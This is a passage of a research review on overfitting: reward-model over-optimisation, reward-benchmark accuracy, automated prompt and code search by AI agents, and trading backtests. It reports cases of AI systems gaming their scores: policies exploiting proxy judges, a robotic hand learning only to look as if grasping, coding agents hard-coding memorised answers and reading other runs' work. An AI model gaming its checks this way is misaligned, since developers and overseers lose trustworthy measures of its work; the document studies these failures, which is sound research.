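The proxy and the reference diverged again. In one run, the proxy was a reasoning judge with 4 billion parameters. Between training steps 320 and 460, the policy's rating by the proxy rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while its rating by the reference fell from 803 to 501. This drop means the reference would prefer the earlier snapshot's stories to the later one's about 85% of the time. The policy wrote new stories at every step, but the same proxy judged them throughout, so the remedy of fresh labels requires new judgements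 from the reference as well as new outputs.

The reasoning judges matched the reference's labels on human-written stories more often than the verdict-only judges did at every size. Yet the verdict-only judges produced policies with higher peak ratings in seven of eight matched comparisons, by an average of 126 points over all eight. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so the result doesn't show that reasoning caused the gap. Each curve comes from a single run, and another run might give a different gap.

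Raychev and colleagues acknowledge that they used the same 1,000 validation records to check the reference, check the proxies and supply the prompts for rating the policies. The reference had not been trained on these records, so reusing them did not cause leakage from its training data. But anything unusual about the records, such as too many prompts of one genre, could affect all three measurements, so they do not independently confirm each other. The researchers also used the reported ratings to pick each run's peak from about 47 snapshots, so the peak ratings are subject to the winner's curse. Because this inflates the peaks for both kinds of judge, it probably explains at most part of the gap.

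### Where the reference may be wrong

With a learned reference, researchers can tell that a policy has exploited the difference between two models, but not whether people would like the results. Gao and colleagues point out that their design leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people really want. They cite, for example, a robotic hand trained on human feedback that learned only to look as if it were grasping a ball.

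The reference can also make mistakes, especially on outputs unlike those it was trained on. In the riddle about holes, it gave a higher reward to "a pothole" than to the usual answer, "a sponge". A fall in the reference reward may therefore partly reflect errors in the reference. The experiment can also understate over-optimisation, because it can't detect errors that the reference shares with the proxy.

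Raychev and colleagues drew their reference and proxies from the same family of models, and the reference, like the more successful proxies, gave verdicts without reasoning. Its ratings may therefore favour policies trained by similar judges. Policies could also earn high ratings with repetitive stories. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the peak snapshot of a policy trained by a verdict-only judge opened with the same line. A larger judge from the same family compared 80 pairs of stories from peak snapshots and preferred the verdict-only policies' stories in 42 of them (52.5%, 95% interval 42 to 63%).

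## What a reward model's held-out accuracy predicts

Experiments with a reference reward use a second scorer to detect when a policy has gone wrong, but developers who train a policy for real use seldom have such a scorer. They usually choose the reward model with the highest accuracy on held-out preference pairs, hoping it will also be the best for selecting outputs or training a policy.

### What the number measures

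Each test case has a prompt x, a preferred reply y⁺ and a rejected reply y⁻. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, give the usual measure, pairwise accuracy:

accuracy = share of cases in which r(x, y⁺) > r(x, y⁻),

where r is the reward model's score. Guessing gives 50%. A lead of 0.01 counts as much as a lead of 10, so the measure depends only on the order within each pair.

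Noisy labels limit the accuracy a reward model can reach. People weigh helpfulness, safety and style differently, and the label records only which reply won. If a fifth of the labels contradict what most people prefer, a reward model that always agrees with the majority scores 80%. A model that agrees with the majority 90% of the time scores 74%, if its mistakes are unrelated to the bad labels.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) reduces this problem by using mostly questions with checkable answers. Its 1,865 prompts cover six areas, including mathematics, factual accuracy and safety. In five of the areas, a reward model scores four replies and gets credit only if the one correct reply scores highest, so guessing gives 25%. Most of the prompts are unreleased questions from real users, which makes leakage less likely.

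Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench, partly because the new test is harder. Malik and colleagues also found that the two scores agreed less closely for other developers' models than for models they had trained themselves. They see this as a possible sign that developers had tuned their models to the older benchmark.

### Sampling error and the best of many models

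At 75% accuracy on 1,000 pairs, the standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 1,000), or about 1.4 percentage points, and a 95% interval runs from about 72% to 78%. When two reward models are evaluated on the same pairs, only the pairs on which they disagree affect the difference in their accuracy. If they disagree on 20% of the pairs, that difference also has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so a two-point lead is weak evidence that the higher-scoring model is better.

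Picking the model with the highest held-out accuracy tends to overestimate that model's true accuracy, an effect called the winner's curse. If 20 reward models each have a true accuracy of 75% and their errors are independent, the best will score about 77.6% on average. The best of 100 will score about 78.4%. This overestimate is smaller among checkpoints from one training run because they make many of the same mistakes.

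The overall score on RewardBench 2 gives each area equal weight, although the instruction-following area has only 160 prompts. The standard error is close to 4 points in that area and about 1.3 for the overall score. Malik and colleagues, who built the benchmark, trained 120 reward models and listed the best one for each of 18 combinations of base model and training data. Eight of the 18 were trained with two passes over the data, against the usual advice to make only one. But most of the 18 were the best of several runs, so with standard errors of this size, which number of passes scored higher may be partly due to luck. In a more detailed comparison, a second pass raised the score by 3.5 points in one set-up and lowered it by 2.7 in another with a higher learning rate.

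### Choosing among 16 replies

To test whether the benchmark predicts performance in use, Malik and colleagues had a policy with 8 billion parameters write 16 replies to each question from seven other tests, which covered skills such as mathematics, coding, factual recall and following instructions. They then measured the quality of the replies that each of 113 reward models scored highest. Across the models, average quality had a correlation of 0.87 with the benchmark score. The 95% interval would be about 0.82 to 0.91 if the models were independent, but many share a base model or training data, so the real uncertainty is larger.

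The researchers deliberately used a weak policy. They also tried three stronger ones, but those policies answered correctly so often that the choice among their replies mattered less, and results on the different tests stopped correlating. The figure of 0.87 therefore applies to a policy that often makes mistakes, and the benchmark may predict less for a policy that is usually right.

### Training a policy

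The results were different for proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same policy, which started with an average score of 54.1 on nine tests.

| Reward models | Number | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched to the policy | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Matched, but trained on flipped labels | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
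| Different base model | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Different training prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

The nine matched reward models came from the same line of models as the policy and had trained on similar prompts. Their benchmark scores spanned 19 points, but the scores of the policies trained with them spanned only 1.2. The best policy was trained with the reward model that had the second-lowest benchmark score.

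The three reward models that scored highest on the benchmark started from Llama Instruct, which Meta had built on the same base model as the policy but developed separately. They gave the best results in best-of-16 sampling, yet PPO with them barely improved the policy. Weakening the KL penalty didn't close the gap. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own line of models.

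The evidence on mismatch comes from five reward models and one policy. Each PPO score is the highest from several checkpoints and settings, which inflates it somewhat and hides any later decline from over-optimisation.

### Six reward models and personal preferences

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao et al., 2026) tested whether reward models can recognise what a particular user wants. The language model Gemini 3 Flash wrote two replies to each of 2,830 questions, one meant to meet the user's known needs and one meant not to. Human raters judged both kinds of reply generally accurate and helpful.

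The researchers then used six reward models with a much smaller policy of 0.5 billion parameters. Another language model scored how well the results met each user's needs. The accuracies below are averages over the benchmark's three subject areas.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 7B | 70.9% | 0.226 | 0.333 |
| Skywork 8B | 68.5% | 0.187 | 0.142 |
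| Skywork 1B | 66.9% | 0.190 | 0.165 |
| Skywork 3B | 66.8% | 0.190 | 0.093 |
| InternLM2 20B | 65.9% | 0.179 | 0.077 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 54.4% | 0.219 | 0.329 |

The rank correlation with accuracy was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. These correlations are too weak to support Ma and colleagues' claim that accuracy on their benchmark faithfully predicts how a reward model will steer a policy. Randomly ordering the six models would give a correlation of at least 0.26 about one time in three and at least 0.37 about one time in four. Two older benchmarks had correlations between 0.03 and 0.14, but six models are too few to show that the new one is better.

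The correlation depends partly on which six reward models Ma and colleagues tested. Without InternLM2 1.8B, it would be 0.7 for best-of-16 and 0.9 for PPO. Ma and colleagues argue that the rankings are reliable because each accuracy has a margin of error of only about 3 points, but that margin accounts for the choice of test pairs, not the choice of models. The accuracies may also be less stable than the margin implies, since a robustness check in the same paper lists 62.0% for Skywork 8B on the original replies.

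The PPO runs had no KL penalty. The untrained policy scored 0.136, so training with two of the reward models made it worse.

### Better selection with lower accuracy

Retraining a single reward model can even move its accuracy and usefulness in opposite directions. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) added a small scoring layer to a frozen model that handles images and text, and trained the layer to score a real caption above a copy with errors, such as a red fence changed to blue.

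The researchers then retrained the layer on the policies' own outputs. The policies wrote 16 replies to each prompt, and the researchers used an automatic check to sort right replies from wrong ones and build 3,462 training pairs. Accuracy on VL-RewardBench, a benchmark with 1,247 pairs, fell from 67.9% to 61.5%, but the retrained layer chose better captions. The share that mentioned an object missing from the image was 5.1 points lower than for the policies' default captions (95% interval 3.1 to 7.1). The layers trained on altered captions had brought no such improvement.

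About 70% of the new pairs came from questions with right or wrong answers, so the training covered much less of what the benchmark tests. The same automatic check supplied the caption labels and measured the final result, so the captions may have improved only in ways that it detects. Captions for one set of prompts left out of the training still improved by 4.1 points, but that improvement was measured with the same check.

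Retraining did not always lower accuracy. Li and colleagues write in their abstract that the retrained layer scored lower on every reward benchmark, but its accuracy on one reasoning test rose from 53.3% to about 54%. With a larger frozen model, retraining the existing layer barely changed accuracy on VL-RewardBench (69.0%, compared with 68.0%).

Models with similar accuracy can also behave differently. Li and colleagues trained two layers on different sets of altered captions. The layers scored 59.7% and 60.3% on one benchmark, but 72.0% and 78.4% at judging whether a reply described things that weren't in the image.

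### Why accuracy and usefulness can part

The test pairs may contain few outputs like the policy's. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, a large commercial model wrote the test pairs, while the reward models judged replies from a policy with 0.5 billion parameters. Li and colleagues found that their scorers ranked a caption above a copy with one planted error at least 93% of the time. That ability did not help the scorers trained on altered captions pick the most truthful of 16 real captions, which differed from one another in many ways.

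Average accuracy also gives no extra weight to errors at the top of the ranking. Sixteen replies form 120 pairs. Suppose a reward model orders the best 15 replies perfectly but puts the worst reply first. It is right on 105 pairs, or 87.5%, but best-of-16 returns the worst reply. Another reward model puts the best reply first and orders the rest at random. Its accuracy is about 56%, but best-of-16 returns the best reply.

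Optimisation can make a rare error common. Let D(y) be the share of output y in the test data, and let ε be the reward model's average absolute error on those data. If a policy produces y with probability π(y), its average error is at most

ε · C, where C is the largest value of π(y)/D(y).

Suppose one worthless output makes up 1 in 10,000 of the outputs from which test sets are drawn. The reward model gives it a score of 2 and scores everything else correctly, between 0 and 1. The average error is only 0.0002, but a policy trained without limit to maximize the score will produce nothing except the worthless output. A test set of 1,000 outputs would miss it about 90% of the time.

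In 2024, Fluri and colleagues proved that a low enough error on the data guarantees low regret, which is the difference in true reward between the best possible policy and the policy chosen by optimising the reward model. But for any fixed error above zero, there are data distributions for which regret can still be high. They found that similar problems remain with a KL penalty.

Best-of-n limits the damage, because it can make an output at most n times as likely as before. With n = 16, an output that the policy writes once in 10,000 replies will be chosen at most 16 times in 10,000. Reinforcement learning has no such fixed limit, which may be one reason benchmark scores predicted best-of-16 results better than PPO results.

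### When accurate scores are nearly equal

Reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the differences between scores, which pairwise accuracy ignores. In the simplest form of training, the push toward or away from an output y is

π(y) · (r(y) − r̄),

where r̄ is the policy's average score on that prompt. If all the policy's replies get nearly the same score, every push is close to zero and the policy hardly changes.

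Suppose one reward model gives three replies scores of 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, and another gives them 0, 1 and 2. Both have the same accuracy and choose the same reply in best-of-n, but the gaps between the second model's scores are 100 times as large, so it pushes the policy harder during training. Malik and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Razin and colleagues, which found that both accuracy and this spread affect how well a reward model works in training. An accurate reward model with little spread can therefore be a worse training signal than a less accurate one with more spread.

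Multiplying all the scores by 100 doesn't help if the spread is narrow on some prompts and wide on others. Some training methods divide the scores on each prompt by their standard deviation, which restores the spread but also magnifies noise when the real differences are tiny. The spread also depends on the policy, because a reward model may clearly separate one policy's replies but give another's almost equal scores.

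### Rejecting bad reward models and ranking good ones

How well a benchmark seems to work depends heavily on which reward models a study includes. In Malik and colleagues' PPO experiment, the correlation between benchmark score and the trained policy's score is about 0.72 across all 17 reward models. It drops to about −0.72 without the three trained on flipped labels, mainly because the mismatched reward models had high benchmark scores and poor PPO results. Among the nine matched reward models, it is about −0.26, which is compatible with no relationship. For best-of-16, removing the three flipped-label models lowers the correlation from 0.92 to 0.66, so the benchmark still helps to rank the rest.

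These results support using a benchmark to reject very poor reward models and to roughly rank models for best-of-n. They give little reason to prefer a reward model that scores 68% over one that scores 60% for PPO.

Even rejecting a reward model for a low benchmark score can be a mistake. A developer who relied on Ma and colleagues' benchmark would have discarded InternLM2 1.8B, which came second of six in both uses. One who relied on VL-RewardBench would have chosen Li and colleagues' original scoring layer over the retrained one, which picked better captions. Both cases come from narrower tasks than those in RewardBench 2, and the first involves a single reward model and a very small policy. But Malik and colleagues' best-of-16 result also comes from a single policy, so although it covers 113 reward models, it can't show how well the benchmark would work with another policy. Li and colleagues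 recommend that developers test how well a reward model picks the best output from their own policy.

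## Experiments with automated search by language models

A developer who wants a better prompt, judge, training script or trading rule can let a language model search for one. The model proposes a change to the current version, and a program scores the result on a fixed set of cases and keeps the change if the score rises. This loop can run hundreds of times on the same cases, so it combines selection luck with adaptive reuse. Experiments published in 2026 seem to give conflicting results on how much harm this does.

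### Models that rewrite their own instructions

Hu and Tang ran the loop on three tasks. In TREC, a model sorts questions into 50 types by the kind of answer they call for. In Banking77, it sorts bank customers' messages into 77 categories. In GSM8K, it solves school mathematics problems. Each starting instruction was one sentence, such as "Classify the question." In each of 20 rounds, the model received its current instruction and four cases it had got wrong, and wrote four new versions of the instruction. The loop adopted the best of the four if it beat the current instruction on the selection set.

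After some exploratory runs, the researchers fixed their hypotheses and tests in a dated plan and started again with new data. They ran eight loops for each combination of model, task and selection-set size, and measured accuracy on 600 held-out cases per task. The four wrong answers now came from a separate pool of 256 cases, so the size of the selection set affected only the scoring. The models were small, with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. The table shows average results in percentage points.

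| Model and task | Held-out gain, 16 cases | Held-out gain, 256 cases | Final score minus held-out accuracy, 16 cases | Final score minus held-out accuracy, 256 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 13.7 | 24.2 | 17.3 | 1.4 |
| 7B, TREC | 14.0 | 20.4 | 16.6 | 1.3 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | −0.5 | 13.2 | 2.7 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 | 3.1 | 19.6 | 4.9 |

In every setting, the final score exceeded held-out accuracy by far less with 256 selection cases than with 16. The reduction was statistically significant in all four settings except Banking77 (p = 0.058). On TREC, a stronger 14B model wrote better instructions for the 1.5B model, but with 16 cases the final score was still 22 points above held-out accuracy.

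The results gave less support to the other hypotheses. Hu and Tang expected larger selection sets to produce better instructions, which happened on TREC but not on GSM8K. They also expected loops with 16 cases to make the model less accurate on Banking77, because the exploratory runs had ended 5.4 points below their starting accuracy. The eight new runs ended only 0.6 points below theirs, although their selection scores had risen by 12.5 points, and only four of them lost accuracy.

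Most proposed changes were harmful in separate runs that scored every candidate on the held-out cases. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped on TREC, but after that only 4 to 39% of rewrites improved on the current instruction, depending on the model and task. A loop that used a small selection set therefore had many chances to accept a bad change.

### Stricter rules for accepting a change

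Hu and Tang compared simple acceptance, which adopts any improvement in the score, with three stricter rules:

- A significance test looks only at cases where the old and new instructions differ in whether they are right, and accepts the new one if it wins more of them than chance would explain at the 5% level.
- Select-then-confirm chooses the best rewrite on half the selection set and adopts it only if it also beats the current instruction on the other half.
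- A shrinkage rule adjusts the measured gains, using the average and spread of true effects in pilot runs, and accepts the best rewrite if its adjusted gain is still positive.

None of the alternative rules beat simple acceptance overall. With 16 cases, loops using the shrinkage rule ended with held-out accuracy 2.1 points lower than loops using simple acceptance (95% interval from 4.3 points lower to 0.1 higher), and loops using select-then-confirm ended 1.6 points lower (standard error 1.2). Loops using the significance test accepted only three changes in 32 runs, so they avoided bad changes but missed 7 to 12 points of real improvement on TREC.

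In isolated decisions, each made with 16 fresh cases, the shrinkage rule improved held-out accuracy by 0.77 points per decision compared with simple acceptance. This advantage disappeared over whole runs, possibly because of what Hu and Tang call lock-in. Suppose the current instruction got 13 of the 16 selection cases right, with a true accuracy of only 65%. A rewrite with a true accuracy of 70% must get at least 14 right to replace it, which happens only about 10% of the time if the two scores are independent. The current instruction's lucky score makes simple acceptance stricter than it looks, so an extra threshold may do little except block good changes.

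Some of the evidence fits this explanation. With 16 cases, measured gains were too high by an average of 9.1 points for changes accepted in the first round and 5.2 points for changes that replaced an already selected instruction. But the researchers made this comparison after seeing the results, and it doesn't isolate the cause. In three exploratory runs on TREC, they drew a new selection set of 64 cases in every round, which removes lock-in. The loops accepted twice as many changes but gained 14.4 points instead of 21.3. These loops also had fewer usable rewrites per round, which may explain part of the difference.

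### Prompt optimisers and better starting points

One-sentence instructions are easy to improve. Starting from one, a newer model with 4 billion parameters gained 37 to 39 points on TREC, nearly all of them in the first round. Hu and Tang therefore also started the loop from an instruction that an earlier run of the loop had produced.

The experiments also included two published prompt optimisers. In GEPA, a language model examines failures and rewrites the instruction, and the optimiser returns the candidate with the highest score on the selection set. MIPROv2 generates a list of instructions and then searches among them. The table compares the gains, in points, on the selection set and on the 600 held-out cases.

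| Search and starting instruction | Task | Measured gain, 16 cases | Held-out gain, 16 cases | Measured gain, 256 cases | Held-out gain, 256 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple loop, improved | TREC | 14.8 | −1.5 | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| Simple loop, improved | Banking77 | 11.7 | 0.2 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| GEPA, one sentence | TREC | 45.0 | 18.5 | 17.0 | 19.0 |
| GEPA, one sentence | Banking77 | 22.5 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 0.8 |
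| GEPA, improved | TREC | 25.0 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| GEPA, improved | Banking77 | 25.0 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| MIPROv2, one sentence | TREC | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, one sentence | Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

The averages for the simple loop come from eight runs, four of which the researchers added after seeing the first four, so these results are exploratory. The other averages come from five runs each. With 16 cases and an improved starting instruction, nearly all of the measured gain was luck.

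GEPA's measured gains were badly inflated with 16 cases, but the instructions it returned were about as good as those it found with 256. Each full evaluation takes fewer scorings with a smaller set, so GEPA could try more candidates. Starting from one sentence and using the same total number of scorings, it built a pool of 91 candidates with 16 cases and only 9 with 256. The wider search seems to have made up for the noisier choice. MIPROv2 considered almost the same list of instructions with either set, so the smaller set gave it no such advantage. On TREC, its held-out gain was 5.6 points higher with 256 cases (standard error 0.7), though this took sixteen times as many scorings.

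These results show that the score GEPA uses to choose an instruction is a poor estimate of the improvement when the selection set is small. They don't cast doubt on GEPA's published gains, which its developers measured on separate test sets.

### Checking the result on 64 new cases

A small held-out check can correct this error on average. For 151 loops with 16 selection cases, Hu and Tang compared several estimates of the total gain with the gain on 300 held-out cases. The selection set overstated the gain by 10.8 points on average, and its typical (root-mean-square) error was 15.5 points. Scoring the starting and current instructions on 64 cases the loop had never used removed the average bias and cut the typical error to 5.7 points. This takes 128 extra scorings, a tenth of the 1,280 the loop nominally uses to compare candidates.

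A typical error of 5.7 points is still nearly as large as the average true gain of 6.2 points. A check of this size can reveal that a reported gain of 25 points is really 2, but it cannot distinguish a true gain of 3 points from none. Hu and Tang estimate that detecting gains of a few points would take a few hundred cases. For loops with 256 selection cases, the 64-case check was unbiased but had a larger typical error (6.7 points) than the selection set (4.7 points).

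Shrinking the measured gains, which needs no new cases, also removed most of the average bias but left a typical error of 10.7 points. It corrected too much on TREC and too little on the other two tasks, because it can't detect an error that all the candidates in a round share.

### Coding agents with thousands of selection cases

Bertran and colleagues found no visible overfitting in a similar search. They had coding agents based on Claude Opus write and revise training scripts for eight tasks, including classifying images, predicting income from census data, training a small language model and training a reward model on human preference pairs. The agents submitted models and received only a score for each. The selection sets for the classification and reward tasks had 5,000 to 50,000 cases. Over up to several hundred rounds, the selection and held-out scores stayed close together on all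 eight tasks.

The researchers then repeated the searches, giving the agents one-bit feedback from the Ladder. These agents did as well on held-out data as those that saw exact scores, or slightly better. On the five classification tasks, selection and held-out accuracy differed by at most 1.9 points. Bertran and colleagues suggest that the agents were often choosing between very different methods, whose effects were large enough to detect without an exact score.

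They also tested whether a short description was enough to recover a successful method:

1. One agent reads the log of the search and writes a prompt of at most 32 or 64 tokens, where a token is a word or part of a word.
2. A fresh agent receives the prompt and the training data, but not the selection data, the original code or the log.
3. The fresh agent trains a model, which passes if its selection score is within 5% of the original model's score.

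A few dozen tokens can't describe the peculiarities of thousands of selection cases, so a gain that depends on them should disappear in this process. A sound method should survive, because another capable agent can fill in the usual details. The researchers tested 41 models that had set new best scores during the searches, and 38 passed at each prompt length. Fresh agents given an empty prompt did only about as well as the original agent's first model, so the short prompts did contain useful information.

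The 5% limit makes this a coarse test. For a model with 94% accuracy, it allows a drop of 4.7 points, more than the largest gap between selection and held-out accuracy in the one-bit searches. On the reward task, the first model had a held-out log loss of 0.672. Guessing has a loss of 0.693, only 3% worse, so it would probably pass. The reward task measured only how well the models predicted preferences, so it doesn't show whether they would be good for training a policy.

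### Agents that could see the answers

Bertran and colleagues then tried to cause overfitting. They put the selection examples and their labels in the agents' workspace and told the agents to maximise the selection score. The agents fine-tuned their models on the selection examples in some tasks and mixed the examples into the training data in others. Of 102 models saved during these searches, 38 had a selection score more than 10% better than their held-out score.

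Fresh agents then tried to reproduce each model from a 128-token prompt. They fell more than 5% short of the selection score for all 38 of the overfitted models and for 6 of the other 64. The design partly explains this high detection rate. The original agents had trained on the selection examples, which the fresh agents couldn't do. With the limits set at 10% and 5%, an overfitted model could escape detection only if a fresh agent recovered roughly half of the false gain. The experiment doesn't show that the test would also catch a gain of a few points from lucky selection.

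Besides changing access to the examples, the researchers shrank five of the selection sets, including one from 5,000 images to 200, and two tasks had noisy labels. On the other three tasks, including reward modelling, they changed only the access and the instructions, and the agents still trained on the selection data.

Agents may also memorise answers without being told to maximise a score at all costs. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop meant to improve a real product. The program being improved reads a speech-recognition transcript, identifies which verses of the Quran the speaker recited, and splits the transcript by verse. Two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, each made three attempts, using 258 recordings. The score measured error, and a program that did nothing scored 2.00.

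Claude Code's programs had an average error of 0.078, and Codex's averaged 0.007. But each Codex program contained 19 to 41 hard-coded verse numbers, largely memorised answers to particular recordings, while Claude Code's programs contained none. Two Codex programs scored better than the reference answers, which had an error of about 0.008 because the labels for two recordings were inconsistent.

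For a second, preregistered study, Askarbekuly and colleagues added held-out recordings and told the agents about them. They also removed the expected answers from the error reports and isolated the runs from one another, because agents had found ways to read other runs' work. The memorised answers disappeared. On the held-out recordings, Codex's programs had an average error of 0.085 in finding and splitting verses, against 0.121 for Claude Code's, but they were worse at rejecting speech that wasn't recitation.

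Codex memorised answers in one study and found the better general method in the other, so evidence of memorisation doesn't mean the rest of a program is worthless. With only three runs per agent, the difference between the agents is uncertain. The researchers made all four changes at once, so it is unclear which one stopped the memorisation.

### Noisy scoring in machine-learning competitions

Sometimes the agent also controls how its work is scored. MLE-bench tests agents on past Kaggle competitions. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study by Toledo and colleagues, in which choosing each final submission by its test score instead of its validation score raised the share of runs that won a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points.

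Overfitting to the validation data can't account for all of the 9 to 13 point difference. Choosing submissions by test score favors those that scored well partly by luck (the winner's curse), so some of the difference would disappear if the chosen submissions were scored on a second test set.

In earlier systems, agents reported their own validation scores and often used a different random split of the data for each candidate. Hambardzumyan and colleagues instead used a fixed split: 80% of the labelled data for training, 10% for scoring candidates during the search and 10% for choosing the final submission. A separate program did the scoring, and the agents could not see the labels in the last two parts.

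The measure of success was the agents' average percentile rank among the human competitors in 30 competitions. With the fixed procedure, the agents reached 71.8 after 24 hours and 76.0 after 72 hours. Without it, they reached 56.8 and 56.3, with standard errors of about 4 points, so two more days of search brought no improvement.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that noisy evaluation, not memorisation of the data, caused the problems in earlier systems. With the fixed procedure, test results kept improving as the search went on. Choosing the final submission on the data already used for the search worked almost as well as choosing it on the unused 10%.

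But noisy evaluation can itself cause selection luck, because a candidate scored on its own random split can win if that split happens to be easy. A common split removes that advantage, so it may have helped by reducing selection luck. The procedure also prevented other errors, such as faulty scoring code that gave perfect results, and the comparison doesn't show how much each part of the procedure contributed.

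### When the sample is a handful of models

Having many test cases doesn't help if a search is overfitting to something else. In *CUA-SPEEDRUN*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) wanted to make it cheaper to test agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard, so they looked for small sets of tasks that would give nearly the same scores and rankings as a full benchmark. They ended up with 50 of the 295 tasks in the OSWorld benchmark. To check a selection method, they used it to choose tasks based on the results of all agents but one, then compared the remaining agent's score on those tasks with its score on the full benchmark.

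When choosing the number of tasks, they required the rankings to correlate at 0.95 or more with those from the full benchmark, both at the chosen number and with one task more and one fewer. This makes a lucky choice less likely, but all three checks use the same agents.

Aggarwal and colleagues also ran an automated search for better selection methods, but its validation gains did not carry over to a held-out model. A method can work well for the agents used to develop it and fail for a new one, no matter how many tasks each agent has completed, so the number of different models is an important part of the sample size for this search.

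### How far the results agree

Sample size can explain much of the apparent conflict between Hu and Tang's results and those of Bertran and colleagues. Sampling noise is about 18 times smaller with 5,000 cases than with 16. If the excess shrinks at the same rate, the 13 to 20 points that Hu and Tang found with 16 cases would become about 1 point with 5,000. A gap that small would be hard to detect, because at 80% accuracy the difference between two samples of 5,000 has a standard error of 0.8 points.

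A short description limits overfitting only if the selection set is large enough, so Bertran and colleagues' explanation, that successful methods have short descriptions, isn't enough by itself. Hu and Tang limited their instructions to 180 words, and the scores were still far too high with 16 cases.

Picking the best candidate is also harder when the candidates perform similarly. Bertran and colleagues' agents started from basic code, so they could make large improvements. On one artificial data set, an agent's first model was right 57% of the time, and the best model found with one-bit feedback was right 75% of the time. Differences that large are easy to detect with thousands of cases. When Hu and Tang started GEPA from an already improved instruction on TREC, the real gain was at most 1.6 points, much smaller than the chance variation in scores on 16 cases. Agents that refine an already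 well-tuned training script might have the same problem even with thousands of cases, if the remaining improvements are only tenths of a point.

Overfitting can occur even when agents never see the selection examples. In Hu and Tang's preregistered runs, the model that wrote the instructions never saw them, yet choosing instructions by score was enough to cause a large excess. An agent that can see the examples can also train on them or copy the answers, which can produce a large false gain even on a big selection set.

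None of these five studies separately varied the number of selection cases, access to the examples and the starting point with the same agents. Hu and Tang varied the number of cases, but only up to 256 and with models that rewrote short instructions. Bertran and colleagues used capable coding agents, but gave them access to the examples at the same time as shrinking the selection sets. An experiment could separate these factors by giving the same coding agents the same task with 16, 256 and 5,000 selection cases, first showing them only scores and then the examples as well, from both a basic and a well-tuned starting point. So far, there is little evidence on how much a capable agent overfits when it sees only scores from a few dozen or a few hundred cases, which is all that many teams have.

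## Selected rules on new data: trading, product tests and benchmarks

Records of how selected rules perform in real use show whether the bias found in experiments also occurs in practice. In trading, costs, market changes and copying by rivals can also make a rule perform worse after it is selected, so their effects have to be separated from those of luck in selection.

### Algorithms on the Quantopian platform

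Quantopian ran a website where the public could write and backtest trading algorithms. In *All that Glitters Is Not Gold* (2016), Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues at Quantopian studied 888 of these algorithms, each with at least six months of data from after its development. An algorithm's Sharpe ratio in the backtest explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later performance.

A figure that low can arise without overfitting. Over six months, luck alone gives a Sharpe ratio a standard deviation of about 1.4, so later results would be hard to predict even from a perfect backtest. For example, if the algorithms' true Sharpe ratios had a standard deviation of 0.37, five-year backtests with no selection would explain only about 2.5% of the variation in six-month results.

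They also found that the more backtests someone had run on a strategy, the further its later performance fell short of the backtest. This result is better evidence of overfitting, because repeated selection would produce this pattern but noise in the later data would not. However, the number of backtests wasn't assigned at random, and people who run more of them may also write different kinds of strategies.

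Volatility, the largest past loss and whether the algorithm hedged its positions were more useful predictors than the Sharpe ratio. A machine-learning model that combined many such features explained 17% of the variation among algorithms it hadn't been trained on. If those algorithms traded over the same months as the ones used for training, the model may have partly learned which trading styles did well in those months.

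### Strategies that banks sold

Investment banks sell trading rules to pension funds and other large investors under the name "alternative beta". A typical rule is to buy cheap shares and bet against expensive ones. Antti Suhonen, Matthias Lennkh and Fabrice Perez compared the backtests of 215 such strategies from 15 banks with their performance after launch. LeCompte summarises the results in *Live Performance of Alternative Beta Products*. The backtests covered 10.7 years on average and the live periods 4.6 years. The median Sharpe ratio was 1.20 in the backtests and 0.31 after launch. Only 18 strategies did at least as well as their backtests, and 65 had negative ratios.

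The share of strategies with negative ratios is close to what noise would produce. If every strategy had a true ratio of 0.31, about a quarter would still have a negative measured ratio over 4.6 years, and 30% actually did. Noise can't explain why so few strategies matched their backtests, since about half would have matched them if there had been no selection and no change in the market.

A Sharpe ratio measured over 10.7 years has a standard deviation of about 0.31, so the drop of 0.89 is 2.9 standard deviations. For selection luck to explain the whole drop, each strategy would have to be the best of more than 300 independent, equally good versions. A bank can easily test 300 versions by computer, but versions of one rule hold many of the same positions, so they aren't independent and the bank would have to test far more.

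Mathematical Investor's *Backtest overfitting in smart beta investments* (2017) reports that the most complex strategies lost about 30 percentage points more of their Sharpe ratio than the simplest. This is consistent with overfitting, because a rule with more settings can be tuned in more ways. The blog post also reports that when Suhonen and his colleagues compared only the three years before launch with the three years after, the median drop was 62%. Many of those six-year windows must have included the financial crisis of 2008–2009, because 96 of the strategies went live between 2005 and 2009, although the post presents the comparison as a way of avoiding the crisis.

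*Banks shelving alternative beta products at increasing pace* reports that banks had retired two in five strategies, and quotes Lennkh as saying that the retired ones had, on average, deteriorated more after launch than the surviving ones. A study that includes only surviving products would therefore understate the drop in performance after launch.

### Good markets before the launch

A bank may launch a strategy just after that whole category of strategies has done well. The backtest then ends in an unusually good period, even if the bank tried only one version of the strategy.

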